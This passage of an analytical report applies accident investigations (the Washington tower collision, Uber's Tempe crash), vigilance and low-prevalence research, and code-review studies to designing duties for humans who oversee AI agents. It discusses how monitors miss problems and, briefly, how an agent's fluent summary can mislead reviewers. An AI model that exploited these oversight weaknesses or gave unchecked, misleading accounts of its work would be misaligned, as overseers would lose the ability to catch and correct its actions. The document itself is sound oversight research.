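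An assistant controller was also on watch. Her main duties were to look out for conflicts, watch the local traffic and help monitor aircraft on final approach. In the last moments she was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The NTSB found that she should have given priority to watching aircraft, because the notes could have waited until traffic was lighter.

The Lexington controller made a similar choice, but the rule on administrative duties that followed that accident would probably not have helped here. The assistant was not supervising the watch, and notes about helicopters are arguably operational work. Listing record-keeping among the tasks to drop first would cover her case better than a ban on "administrative" work.

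The assistant usually managed traffic flows and worked control positions to stay qualified. In the month before the collision, she had spent 97 minutes as an assistant and no time on helicopter control. She still met the FAA's currency requirements, and the NTSB did not list her limited practice as a cause. Even so, a minimum number of practice hours in an employer's competence clause may not guarantee much fluency.

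### The supervisor's view of the traffic

Investigators asked all three to rate the traffic on a scale from 1 to 5. The controller rated its volume 4 and its complexity 3 or 4, and the assistant rated its volume 3 or 4 and its complexity 4. The supervisor, who had the authority to split the positions, gave the lowest ratings overall, with 3 for volume and 2 for complexity. The supervisor also said that the tower had been working "one helicopter at a time" in the hour before the collision, but between three and five helicopters had been on the controller's frequency in the last 20 minutes.

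The supervisor had worked various positions for more than four hours, including almost two and a half hours as supervisor without a break. Under the agreement between the FAA and the controllers' union, employees should not have to work more than two consecutive hours without a break, but the agreement doesn't cover supervisors. The NTSB concluded that he was probably less alert because of his long time on position and his complacency.

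Nobody measured his alertness, so the board inferred that conclusion from the length of his watch, his failure to notice the rising traffic, and laboratory research on working at a task for long periods. He told investigators that he had felt good that day. A supervisor fresh from a break might also have left the positions combined if he considered that normal. Limiting supervisors' hours is sensible, but it might not have changed this decision.

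The tower's procedures listed seven factors to consider before combining the positions, such as weather, staffing and the volume of helicopter traffic. But there were no thresholds, and supervisors had no method for weighing the factors against each other during a shift. The NTSB named the absence of a process for assessing risks in real time as one of the causes. Its recommendations, which NTSB (2026) sent to the FAA in February 2026, include these:

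| Problem on the night | Recommendation to the FAA |
|---|---|
| Supervisors had no mandatory breaks | Limit the time supervisors spend on position |
| The supervisor had no method for judging risk during the shift | Develop a risk assessment tool for supervisors |
| Nobody had to record why the positions were combined | Require a log entry, with a reason, whenever a tower combines another position with local control or the supervisor also works a control position |
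| Controllers did not know how to apply threat and error management, a method for spotting and containing risks | Train all controllers in it every year, using realistic scenarios |
| The conflict alert gave no sign of severity | Make alerts reflect how serious the conflict is |

The log is the easiest of these to copy. The NTSB reasons that a supervisor who has to write down why they combined two positions is more likely to think about the risk. This is plausible, but inspectors found in February 2020 that the tower's staff had combined or separated the positions without making the required entries. A log that the software fills in automatically, with a box for the overseer's reason, would prevent some of these omissions.

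### The helicopter route and the other causes

Staffing was only one of the causes. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with another, the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. A helicopter over the eastern shore of the river at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an aeroplane on the normal glide path to that runway. The gap was smaller for a helicopter further out over the water.

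The FAA's own controllers at the airport had proposed moving the route after a near miss in 2013, and later asked the agency to mark the area on charts as a hotspot. The FAA refused because it used that term only for places on the ground. Between January 2018 and February 2025, aeroplanes and helicopters on the two local routes came within 500 feet of each other 348 times, according to radar data. The FAA had not been using the data to track these encounters, and it could not produce records of the annual route reviews that its own order required.

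The helicopter was also flying too high, partly because the Army had not made sure that its pilots understood how far their altimeters could be wrong. The helicopter crew did not keep the airliner in sight, and radio interference prevented them from hearing the word "circling", which meant that the airliner was heading for a different runway. The airliner's collision warning system did not issue instructions to climb or descend at such a low altitude. The airport was accepting more arrivals than it could comfortably handle, and the tower's operations manager said that district management had called a request for fewer arrivals "too political".

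With a safer route, the same controller could have made the same mistakes without anyone being killed. Staffing the positions separately would not necessarily have prevented the collision. The NTSB says only that the helicopter "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory". Some controllers preferred to combine the positions when few helicopters were flying, because they then didn't have to coordinate with a colleague. For an organisation that runs AI agents, the equivalent of moving the route is limiting what the agent can do, and this should come before any attempt to make the overseer more watchful.

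The investigation also did not establish how dangerous combined positions are in general. The supervisor called the arrangement standard, so the tower had presumably worked this way on many evenings that ended safely. Estimating the added risk would require comparing the rate of close encounters when the positions were combined with the rate when they were separate, and the NTSB published no such comparison. Simple averages would be misleading if supervisors mostly combine positions when traffic is light. An employer of overseers is better placed to measure the equivalent risk, because it can log how many agents each person oversees every hour and compare how many errors get through at similar volumes of work.

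### One operator in a test car

In March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental driving system controlled the car, and one employee sat behind the wheel. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the employee's duties were to oversee the system, monitor the road and take control in an emergency.

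The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the operator to intervene. Uber also deactivated Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. The operator could intervene in the time left only if she was already looking at the road.

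A camera inside the car showed that the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before impact. In those five seconds the car travelled roughly 300 feet. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

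The operator gave a different account at first. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's interface and had not been using either of her phones. The interface was a tablet in the car, so operators had a legitimate reason to look away from the road. A duty definition for this job should specify how long they may look away, or require the car to stop before they read anything lengthy.

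Uber had previously put two people in each test car. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber switched to one person less than five months before the crash, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise affiliate, used two. The NTSB accepted that the tablet had made monitoring simpler, but found that removing the second person had given the remaining person more to do and taken away a safeguard.

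The cameras recorded Uber's operators on every trip, so the company could have checked whether they were paying attention, but it rarely reviewed the footage. It therefore had little idea how many other operators used their phones on trips that ended safely. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, impairment by drugs or alcohol, and inexperience. It attributed the operator's long distraction to automation complacency and criticised Uber for not doing enough to counter it.

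She had been supervising the system for about 19 minutes when the crash happened, so a limit on the length of a watch would probably not have prevented it. Such a limit may still help on longer shifts. Weekly reviews of the recordings might have prevented the crash, as might a rule that operators must put their phones out of reach.

After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. It also kept Volvo's safety systems available while its own system was driving. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that its revised software would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The NTSB said the changes to supervision "begin to address" the earlier failings, but it gave no measurements of how much better the operators then watched the road.

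Adding a second operator doesn't fully solve the problem. In the Washington tower, the assistant and the supervisor were both supposed to look out for conflicts, and neither gave a warning in time. Two people are more useful if their written duties assign one to watch continuously and the other to handle the screen and the notes.

### Blame and the moral crumple zone

Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, which quickly settled with the victim's family, as Streetsblog SF (2019) reported. A grand jury in Arizona indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

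Her case is often discussed in terms of *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator may have had little control over what the system did. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

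Much of the Tempe crash fits this description. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking, removed the operator's colleague from the car, and designed a system that failed to recognise a pedestrian. The operator made none of these decisions, but she was the only person convicted.

A reader could object that she had a clear duty and neglected it. She had a steering wheel, a brake and, in the NTSB's view, probably enough time to react. She was there mainly to watch the road, and no reasonable reading of that duty allows watching a television show. The NTSB, which doesn't assign blame, named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. In the Washington case, by contrast, it put the FAA's decisions ahead of the tower team's mistakes.

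This reply is right that Uber's failings don't excuse the operator, but Uber is still responsible for them, and a company that expects people to become complacent has a duty to check on them. The reply is also much stronger for someone who chooses to stream a show than for someone whose attention drifts while they are trying to monitor the system. The Washington controller was working hard throughout. Punishing a person in his position would do little to prevent another collision if the route and the workload stayed the same.

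A duty definition can create a moral crumple zone. Suppose the shop with the refund agent requires its employee to open the order record before every approval, which takes two minutes, and then sends 60 requests an hour. The employee would need two hours to do each hour's work. When a false claim gets through, the manager can blame the employee for breaking a clause that nobody could have obeyed. The definition should therefore also state the employer's duties, such as capping the queue and checking that overseers have the time and controls they need.

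## Experiments on long watches, rare problems and secondary tasks

The NTSB relied partly on laboratory research into long watches when it concluded that the Washington supervisor was probably less alert. That research began with a clock test that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948. People watched a pointer step around a dial and reported the occasional double step. They reliably missed more double steps after the first half hour, and psychologists have since found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks.

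### How soon detection falls, and what restores it

*Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, which summarises earlier studies, reports that most of the fall occurs in the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15.

A US Army experiment had similar results in a more realistic setting. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) had 22 soldiers watch a map in a drone simulator for two hours at a time. The soldiers pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when a hostile symbol appeared. With four events a minute, they answered about 92% correctly in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% after that. With 19 events a minute, they averaged about 91% and showed no clear decline. This suggests that having too little to do was the bigger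 problem, although accuracy also fell in the busy condition on a second day.

A reviewer may catch fewer problems because they have become worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones, which signal detection theory calls a loss of sensitivity. They may also see the difference as well as before but want more evidence before they stop anything, which is a stricter criterion. Researchers calculate both from the detection rate H and the false alarm rate F:

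- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution lies. Suppose a reviewer starts by catching 84% of harmful items and wrongly stopping 16% of harmless ones, so that d′ is about 2 and c is 0. An hour later the reviewer catches only 69%. If the false alarm rate has fallen to 7%, d′ is still about 2 and c has risen to 0.5, so the reviewer has only become more reluctant to stop items. If the false alarm rate is still 16%, d′ has fallen to 1.5, so the reviewer has become worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones.

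Researchers disagree about whether people on a long watch lose sensitivity to signals or become more reluctant to report them. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of this dispute in *The vigilance decrement*. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in most of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. The average fall was 0.71, measured in units of the random variation in scores. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in easy tasks raise so few false alarms that the rate has no room to fall, which makes growing reluctance look like lost sensitivity. They asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and added misleading words for other animals. When they compared only the misleading words with the targets, they found growing reluctance but no loss of sensitivity.

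Klein and Feltmate accept that the problem is real but think Thomson and colleagues dismiss too much of the older evidence. A third possibility is that people stop attending for short periods. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the fall in performance over time one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and say that explaining it remains a central open problem.

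An employer doesn't have to wait for the answer, but should record false alarms as well as misses. If the detection rate and the number of false alarms both fall, the overseer may need clearer permission to stop the agent. If only the detection rate falls, a rest is probably the better remedy.

Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on how well people were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched for double steps while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Interrupting them for 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced the fall in detection and the slowing of their responses. An overseer on that schedule would lose six minutes an hour, and the agent could pause during each interruption.

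These experiments support a starting limit of about 30 minutes of continuous live watching before a break or a change of task. They don't show that 30 minutes is better than 20 or 40, and an employer should adjust the limit once it has its own results.

### Why people miss rare problems

An overseer's detection rate also depends on how common problems are. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images for a target. When the researchers cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%. Because of this prevalence effect, an employer who tests overseers on a batch in which half the refunds are false will overestimate the share they catch in real work, where false refunds are rarer.

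*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were less willing to report one. Their criterion for doing so was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices, so experience alone is unlikely to protect an overseer from this effect.

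The true effect may be smaller than this average. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals prefer striking results, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Telling people after every item whether they were right made the shift larger, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing to find. In a study of road hazards, the effect appeared only with such feedback. Overseers seldom learn straight away whether each decision was right, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. The figures could also understate it if harmful actions by an agent are rarer than the targets in most of the studies, which appeared in 2% to 5% of items.

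People also give up sooner when threats are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes evidence that they look at fewer objects in each X-ray image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to fix the problem by making people search longer or more thoroughly. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the effect, although Caruso and colleagues cite evidence that a delay can reduce the shift. Showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at didn't help. Recording them on video improved detection overall, but the disadvantage for rare targets was as large as before. Disabling an approval button for ten seconds is therefore a weak safeguard.

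One change of task did remove the effect. Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. People then often picked the real target when there was one, but they also picked something in every harmless display. The effect came back when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item really was a target. A shop could still have its employee pick the most suspicious refund in every batch of 20 and send it to a colleague. That would mean 50 extra checks per thousand refunds, and nobody seems to have tested whether the colleague would approve them without checking properly.

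### Seeded checks in airports and laboratories

Airport security has for years used seeded checks called threat image projection. The system adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies screeners immediately when they spot one. Becker and colleagues report that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. They also cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports with the system than at airports without it, and called the work more engaging. That comparison may reflect other differences between the airports, and US data on screeners' performance are classified.

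Becker and colleagues tested the principle on students, who searched for a letter T among 12 letters. In the first experiment, 102 students judged 250 ordinary displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 planted displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

The later experiments show a serious limit, because planting one type of target did not reliably help people find another type. Students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often they planted each. When every planted target was a T, the students found more real Ts but no more real Os, and the reverse happened when every planted target was an O. In another experiment, four-fifths of the planted targets were of one type. Detection of that type rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other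 rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because planted targets drew people's eyes towards things that looked like them.

If the shop plants only duplicate claims, its employee will probably get better at spotting duplicates but not forged receipts. The planted items should cover every kind of problem the employer knows about, though they can't prepare anyone for a problem nobody has imagined.

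Planted targets helped even without feedback, so Becker and colleagues think they work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, particularly after a miss, because people learn nothing from a planted target they don't notice. This advice is consistent with Caruso and colleagues' result if the overseer gets feedback on planted problems but not after each harmless item.

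Improving detection with seeded checks also takes far more of them than measuring it does. The students saw one planted display for every five ordinary ones. The same ratio would add 200 false claims to every thousand refund requests, and checking them at two minutes each would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. Twenty planted claims would take 40 minutes and would show whether the employee catches nearly all of them or only about half.

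Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and only one worked. That method, short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, also increased false alarms. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen the images. Seeded checks are well worth using for measurement, but an employer that also expects them to improve detection should compare results with and without them.

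### How far this applies to an agent's trace

In most vigilance experiments the signal is brief and anyone who looks away misses it, but a saved trace stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not fall over time when signals persist. Someone who watches a log scroll past, or who must stop an agent before it finishes an action, is therefore closer to Mackworth's volunteers than someone who reads the trace the next morning.

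The prevalence experiments resemble trace reading more closely. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, experts in screening work examine complex images that stay in view until they choose to move on. These experts can be quick to give up or to dismiss an odd detail, and someone reading their fortieth trace of the day could plausibly do the same.

Even so, spotting a letter T is a very simple task. Becker and colleagues' students knew exactly what they were looking for and took about three seconds to decide that a display of 12 letters contained no target. In Passi and Singh's fruit-fly case, alertness alone would not have been enough, because the researchers had to understand how the agent should have calculated the average before they could see that it had done something else. Traces also contain many steps that look odd but are harmless, so false alarms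 are likely to be much more common than in these experiments.

*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) contrasts two sides of an old argument about whether the vigilance decrement is a product of laboratory conditions. Hancock attributes the decline to typical laboratory displays, which bore people and give them little control. Warm and colleagues reply that automation turns more and more operators into monitors, however good the display. Overseers of agents seem to fit the second description, but the size of any decline over a session of approval prompts has to be measured in tests with agents. Staffing calculations therefore shouldn't use percentages from laboratory tasks with clocks and letters.

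### Missed failures when people also have other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the most direct evidence for restricting secondary tasks. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, which the person was supposed to catch.

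For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures. The researchers took this as a sign of complacency, since these people had less reason to keep checking.

When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. They could therefore do the monitoring, and missed failures because the steering and fuel management interfered, not because the failures were too hard to see or people were too trusting to look. This supports a rule that assigns the other work to someone else.

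The experiment is a limited basis for banning other work during a watch. Each session lasted half an hour, about as long as it took Mackworth's volunteers to start doing worse at a single task. A ban might therefore help in the first half hour of a watch but much less in the third. The other tasks in the experiment were also compulsory and needed attention throughout, unlike an email that can wait.

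The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the related tendency to follow a faulty decision aid. A clause telling overseers to avoid complacency is therefore likely to have as little effect as Mackworth's urging.

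### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Banning other work may cause problems if the main task gives people almost nothing to do. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) had people supervise simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, with the system prompting them for input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time. Four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time, and the researchers suggest that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently.

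*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) is a master's thesis that appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Each of the 30 participants supervised four vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The required work took 1.87% of the session, or about four and a half minutes. Participants had phones, books, snacks and internet access, and there were two other people in the room. On average, they gave the task their full attention for 34% of the time, divided their attention for 22% and ignored the task for 44%. Full attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

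The runner-up spent about two hours in a political debate, much of it with his back to the screen, but he returned to his vehicles about 42 times an hour. He scored 0.28 on a scale from zero (perfect) to eight (worst). The winner, who was distracted only 12% of the time, scored 0.23. Whenever the runner-up turned to his screen, his debating partner worked on a project on her own laptop, and she did not finish among the top performers.

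This case is weak evidence that distraction helps, because participants chose their own distractions and the runner-up might have done as well or better without the debate. Across the whole group, people who paid more attention tended to perform slightly better. Those who did worst at destroying hostile targets were distracted 56% of the time, compared with 41% for those who did best. The accounts also differ on details. By the thesis's figures, only three of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the session.

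Hart's participants also spent 11.4% of the session operating the system, about six times as long as it required. The busier participants found and destroyed targets faster, but the automation tracked targets less well when they kept interrupting it. A bored overseer might likewise start correcting an agent that is doing fine.

The same laboratory then tried to teach the runner-up's habit to other people. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues gave nine participants two four-hour sessions, one with chimes that prompted them to check the screen. The chimes did not improve their scores. These participants were distracted only 12% of the time, and some found it confusing to hear a reminder when they were already paying attention. The most distracted participant scored above average with the chimes, but one person is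 weak evidence. Reminders might suit overseers whose attention drifts, and software could send them only to people who haven't touched the screen for some time.

### Which secondary tasks a definition should ban

The experiments differ in what the other work was and whether people could leave it.

| Experiment | Other work | Could people drop it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, monitoring only | None | | People caught failures very efficiently |
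| Parasuraman and colleagues, several tasks | Steering and fuel management | No | Many more missed failures when reliability was constant |
| Kelley and colleagues, added task | Keeping a drone's camera on a target | No | No clear benefit; groups of only five to ten |
| Hart | Conversation, phones, reading | Yes | Some distracted people were among the best performers |

Being able to drop the other task seems important, but it isn't enough. The system in Hart's experiment signaled events with a blinking button or a message, and most events could wait. A late response lowered the participant's score. When an agent's mistake takes effect in seconds, an overseer who keeps looking away will often see it too late.

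Suppose an overseer looks back every G seconds, and a harmful action starts at a random moment and takes T seconds to complete, where T is shorter than G. The chance that the overseer looks while there is still time to stop it is T/G. The runner-up looked back about every 86 seconds, so he would have roughly a 12% chance of catching a ten-second action in time, even if he recognised it instantly. If his looks were evenly spaced, he would always look at least once during a two-minute action.

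Whether to ban secondary tasks also depends on how often events occur. When the overseer has something to judge every few seconds, any other task constantly competes with the main one. But if a prompt comes only every half hour, a ban leaves the overseer with nothing to do, and the behavior of Hart's participants suggests that people will then find something anyway. It is better for the employer to choose a secondary task than to ban them all.

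A second task probably also does more harm if it uses the same sense as the monitoring. Someone can read a trace while listening to the radio, but not while reading email. None of these experiments tested this by changing only the sense, and Hart's runner-up turned away from his screen to talk. A clause shouldn't permit telephone calls merely because they leave the eyes free. A call with a customer is also hard to drop, since somebody is waiting.

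A duty definition should therefore ban or allow secondary tasks depending on how the overseer checks the agent. If the overseer watches live and must stop harmful actions within seconds, the definition should ban all other work and keep each watch short. If the agent actually waits for approval and the delay causes no harm, the overseer can do other work between prompts, provided they can drop it at once, but should do nothing else while a prompt is open. Someone reviewing finished work can take breaks and switch tasks between cases, so the definition only needs to require that they finish one case before starting something else.

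For the refund agent, the clause could read: "While a refund request is open, do no other work. Between requests you may answer email, but you must not take calls or attend meetings." This is less strict than the NTSB's proposal after Lexington because the refund agent, unlike an aircraft, can stop and wait while the person overseeing it finishes an email. This holds only if nobody has configured the agent to pay out unanswered requests.

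## Records from code review and content moderation

Volunteers in the attention experiments judged simple displays for a few hours at most, but code reviewers and content moderators judge real items for years, and software records most of their decisions. Like an overseer, a code reviewer decides whether somebody else's work may take effect, and AI agents produce a growing share of that work. Moderators often have only seconds for each decision, so their job resembles answering a long series of approval prompts.

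### Who may approve a change

Formal code review dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM described an inspection in six stages, from planning to follow-up. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), it could take up to 3% of a project's total effort.

Most teams now use a lighter process. A developer proposes a change to the shared code by submitting a pull request on a website such as GitHub. The site shows which lines the change would add or remove, and automated tests run on the changed code. A colleague reads the change and either approves it or asks for corrections. Someone then merges the approved change into the shared code.

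On GitHub, authors cannot approve their own pull requests (GitHub, *Approving a pull request with required reviews*). Similarly, if a developer asks Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, for a change in a project that requires approvals, that developer's approval doesn't count towards the required number (GitHub, *Review output from Copilot*). The shop could copy this rule, so that an employee who tells the refund agent to clear a backlog isn't the only person who approves the payments.

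GitHub's *About protected branches* lists further rules that projects can add. Projects can require a set number of approvals, or approval from a "code owner", a person named in advance as responsible for the changed files. They can also cancel an approval automatically if the change is altered afterwards. An overseer's approval should also lapse if the refund agent raises the amount after the overseer approves it. All of these rules are optional, and by default they don't apply to a project's administrators.

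In September 2026, GitHub began letting administrators count Copilot's approval of a pull request towards the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Where it is on, two approvals do not necessarily mean that two people agreed, so a duty definition should state which approvals must come from a person.

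### The advice to read 200 to 400 lines at a time

The best-known workload limits in code review come from SmartBear, a company that sells review software. Fifty developers at Cisco used its product for ten months to review every change to a conferencing system, and SmartBear analysed 2,500 of the reviews. Its account of the study, published by CMCrossroads, advises reviewers to read no more than 200 lines at once, or 400 at most, to go no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

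SmartBear based its one-hour limit partly on its advice that reviewers read at most 400 lines, at no more than 400 lines an hour. It added that other studies support the one-hour limit.

SmartBear had a commercial interest in the subject, but its choice of measure is a bigger problem. It judged reviews by the number of defects found per thousand lines, without knowing how many defects the code contained. Suppose one change has 200 lines and another has 1,000, and each contains ten defects. A reviewer who finds six in each detects 60% both times, but SmartBear's measure falls from 30 defects per thousand lines to 6. Large changes often contain a lot of routine code, so some of the fall that SmartBear saw may have had nothing to do with attention.

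Other work supports the general direction of the advice, though not the exact numbers. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites research by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers were more effective on smaller changes. It also quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too many.

*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that developers who checked their own code read over 700 lines an hour and caught 14% of the defects, while colleagues who inspected it at a little over 200 lines an hour caught 68%. Because the colleagues were both slower and reading someone else's work, these figures support a speed limit and a ban on self-approval together, but don't show how much each one helps.

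In an experiment reported in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018), reviewers reported fewer false problems when a large change was split into coherent parts, but they did not find more real defects. A rule that makes an agent submit its work in smaller pieces may therefore reduce false alarms without raising the detection rate, particularly if the same person still has to read all the pieces.

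### Queues, file order and missed bugs

In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues studied 28,127 reviews of changes that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, merged in 2013. An algorithm traced each bug fix back to the change that introduced the faulty lines. By this measure, 54% of the reviews had approved a change containing a bug. The median change was only 34 lines long, so keeping changes short did not prevent most of these misses.

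The true figure is probably lower. The algorithm sometimes wrongly traced bugs to changes in comments or formatting, and the researchers could not separate bug reports from requests for new features. Some bugs would also have been impossible to spot by reading the code.

Reviewers with longer queues missed more bugs, as did less experienced reviewers and those with larger changes to read. In the researchers' model of the whole project, doubling the size of a change was associated with about six times as much extra risk as doubling the reviewer's queue. All the technical and personal factors together explained only 12% to 17% of the variation. This is reasonable evidence for capping both the queue and the size of each item, but it doesn't show where an employer should set either cap.

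The position of a problem also affects whether reviewers notice it. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. In the paper's own study of 330,343 pull requests, each additional file reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would cut those odds by about 60%.

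An agent's trace usually lists its steps in the order it took them, so a payment or deletion often comes near the end, where a tired reader may look least carefully. Putting the riskiest action first would be easy. None of these studies tested this on traces, but the experiment on file order makes it worth trying.

Rahman and colleagues also found that pull requests with about ten files had the lowest rate of later bugs, which complicates the advice to keep changes small. Those with two or three files did worse, perhaps because reviewers saw too little context. They counted a file as buggy if the next change to it was part of a bug fix, even if the bug had nothing to do with the earlier change. This crude measure labels more than half of all files as buggy, so the pattern is only weak evidence for preferring ten files to three. Still, an overseer who sees a single refund without the customer's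 earlier claims could easily miss a duplicate.

### What reviewers look for, and what authors tell them

Code reviewers spend much of their effort on things other than serious bugs. *The End of Code Review* cites research at Microsoft by Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews there did not find deep errors of logic and were mainly valuable for spreading knowledge and making code easier to maintain. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that only about 1% of review comments concern security. A reviewer whose only instruction is "review this" will probably comment on whatever is easiest to see, so a duty definition should name the problems the reviewer has to look for.

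*The End of Code Review* argues that coding agents should replace human inspection. The weak record of human reviewers supports using agents for routine line-by-line checks. But it doesn't show that an agent would catch what people miss, and an agent that reviews another agent's work may misunderstand the task in the same way. People can also check things that the text of a change doesn't contain, such as whether a customer received a parcel.

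An author's explanations can help or mislead a reviewer. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the code for the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in that code. SmartBear thought the authors might have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. It examined 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked elsewhere in the code.

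That conclusion may not hold for agents. An agent can write a fluent summary without having rechecked its work, so its summary is weaker evidence that someone has already removed the mistakes. The shop could require its employee to look at the order record before reading the agent's reasons.

### Who reviews code that agents write

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to public GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review of any kind, and people took part in reviewing 16%.

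These figures may reflect the projects more than the agents. When the researchers compared pull requests within the same projects, 71% of those from agents and 65% of those from people had a review. Their counts also imply that a person helped review about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

People took part differently in reviews of agents' work. Among reviewed pull requests, 8% of those from agents had only human reviewers, compared with 25% of those from people. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, while fewer than 2% of their comments on human work were. These instructions are useful, but a count of human comments doesn't distinguish them from judgments about whether a change should go ahead.

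Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked only at merged pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for code written by people.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the comparison between agents and people can reverse depending on whether the developer who requested an agent's work counts as an independent reviewer or as the author. In 40% of cases, that developer was the only person who examined the work, while the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. GitHub's rule for Copilot treats the developer as the author. A duty definition should do the same for high-stakes actions, in line with Mitchell and colleagues' proposal that approvers should not gain from their approvals.

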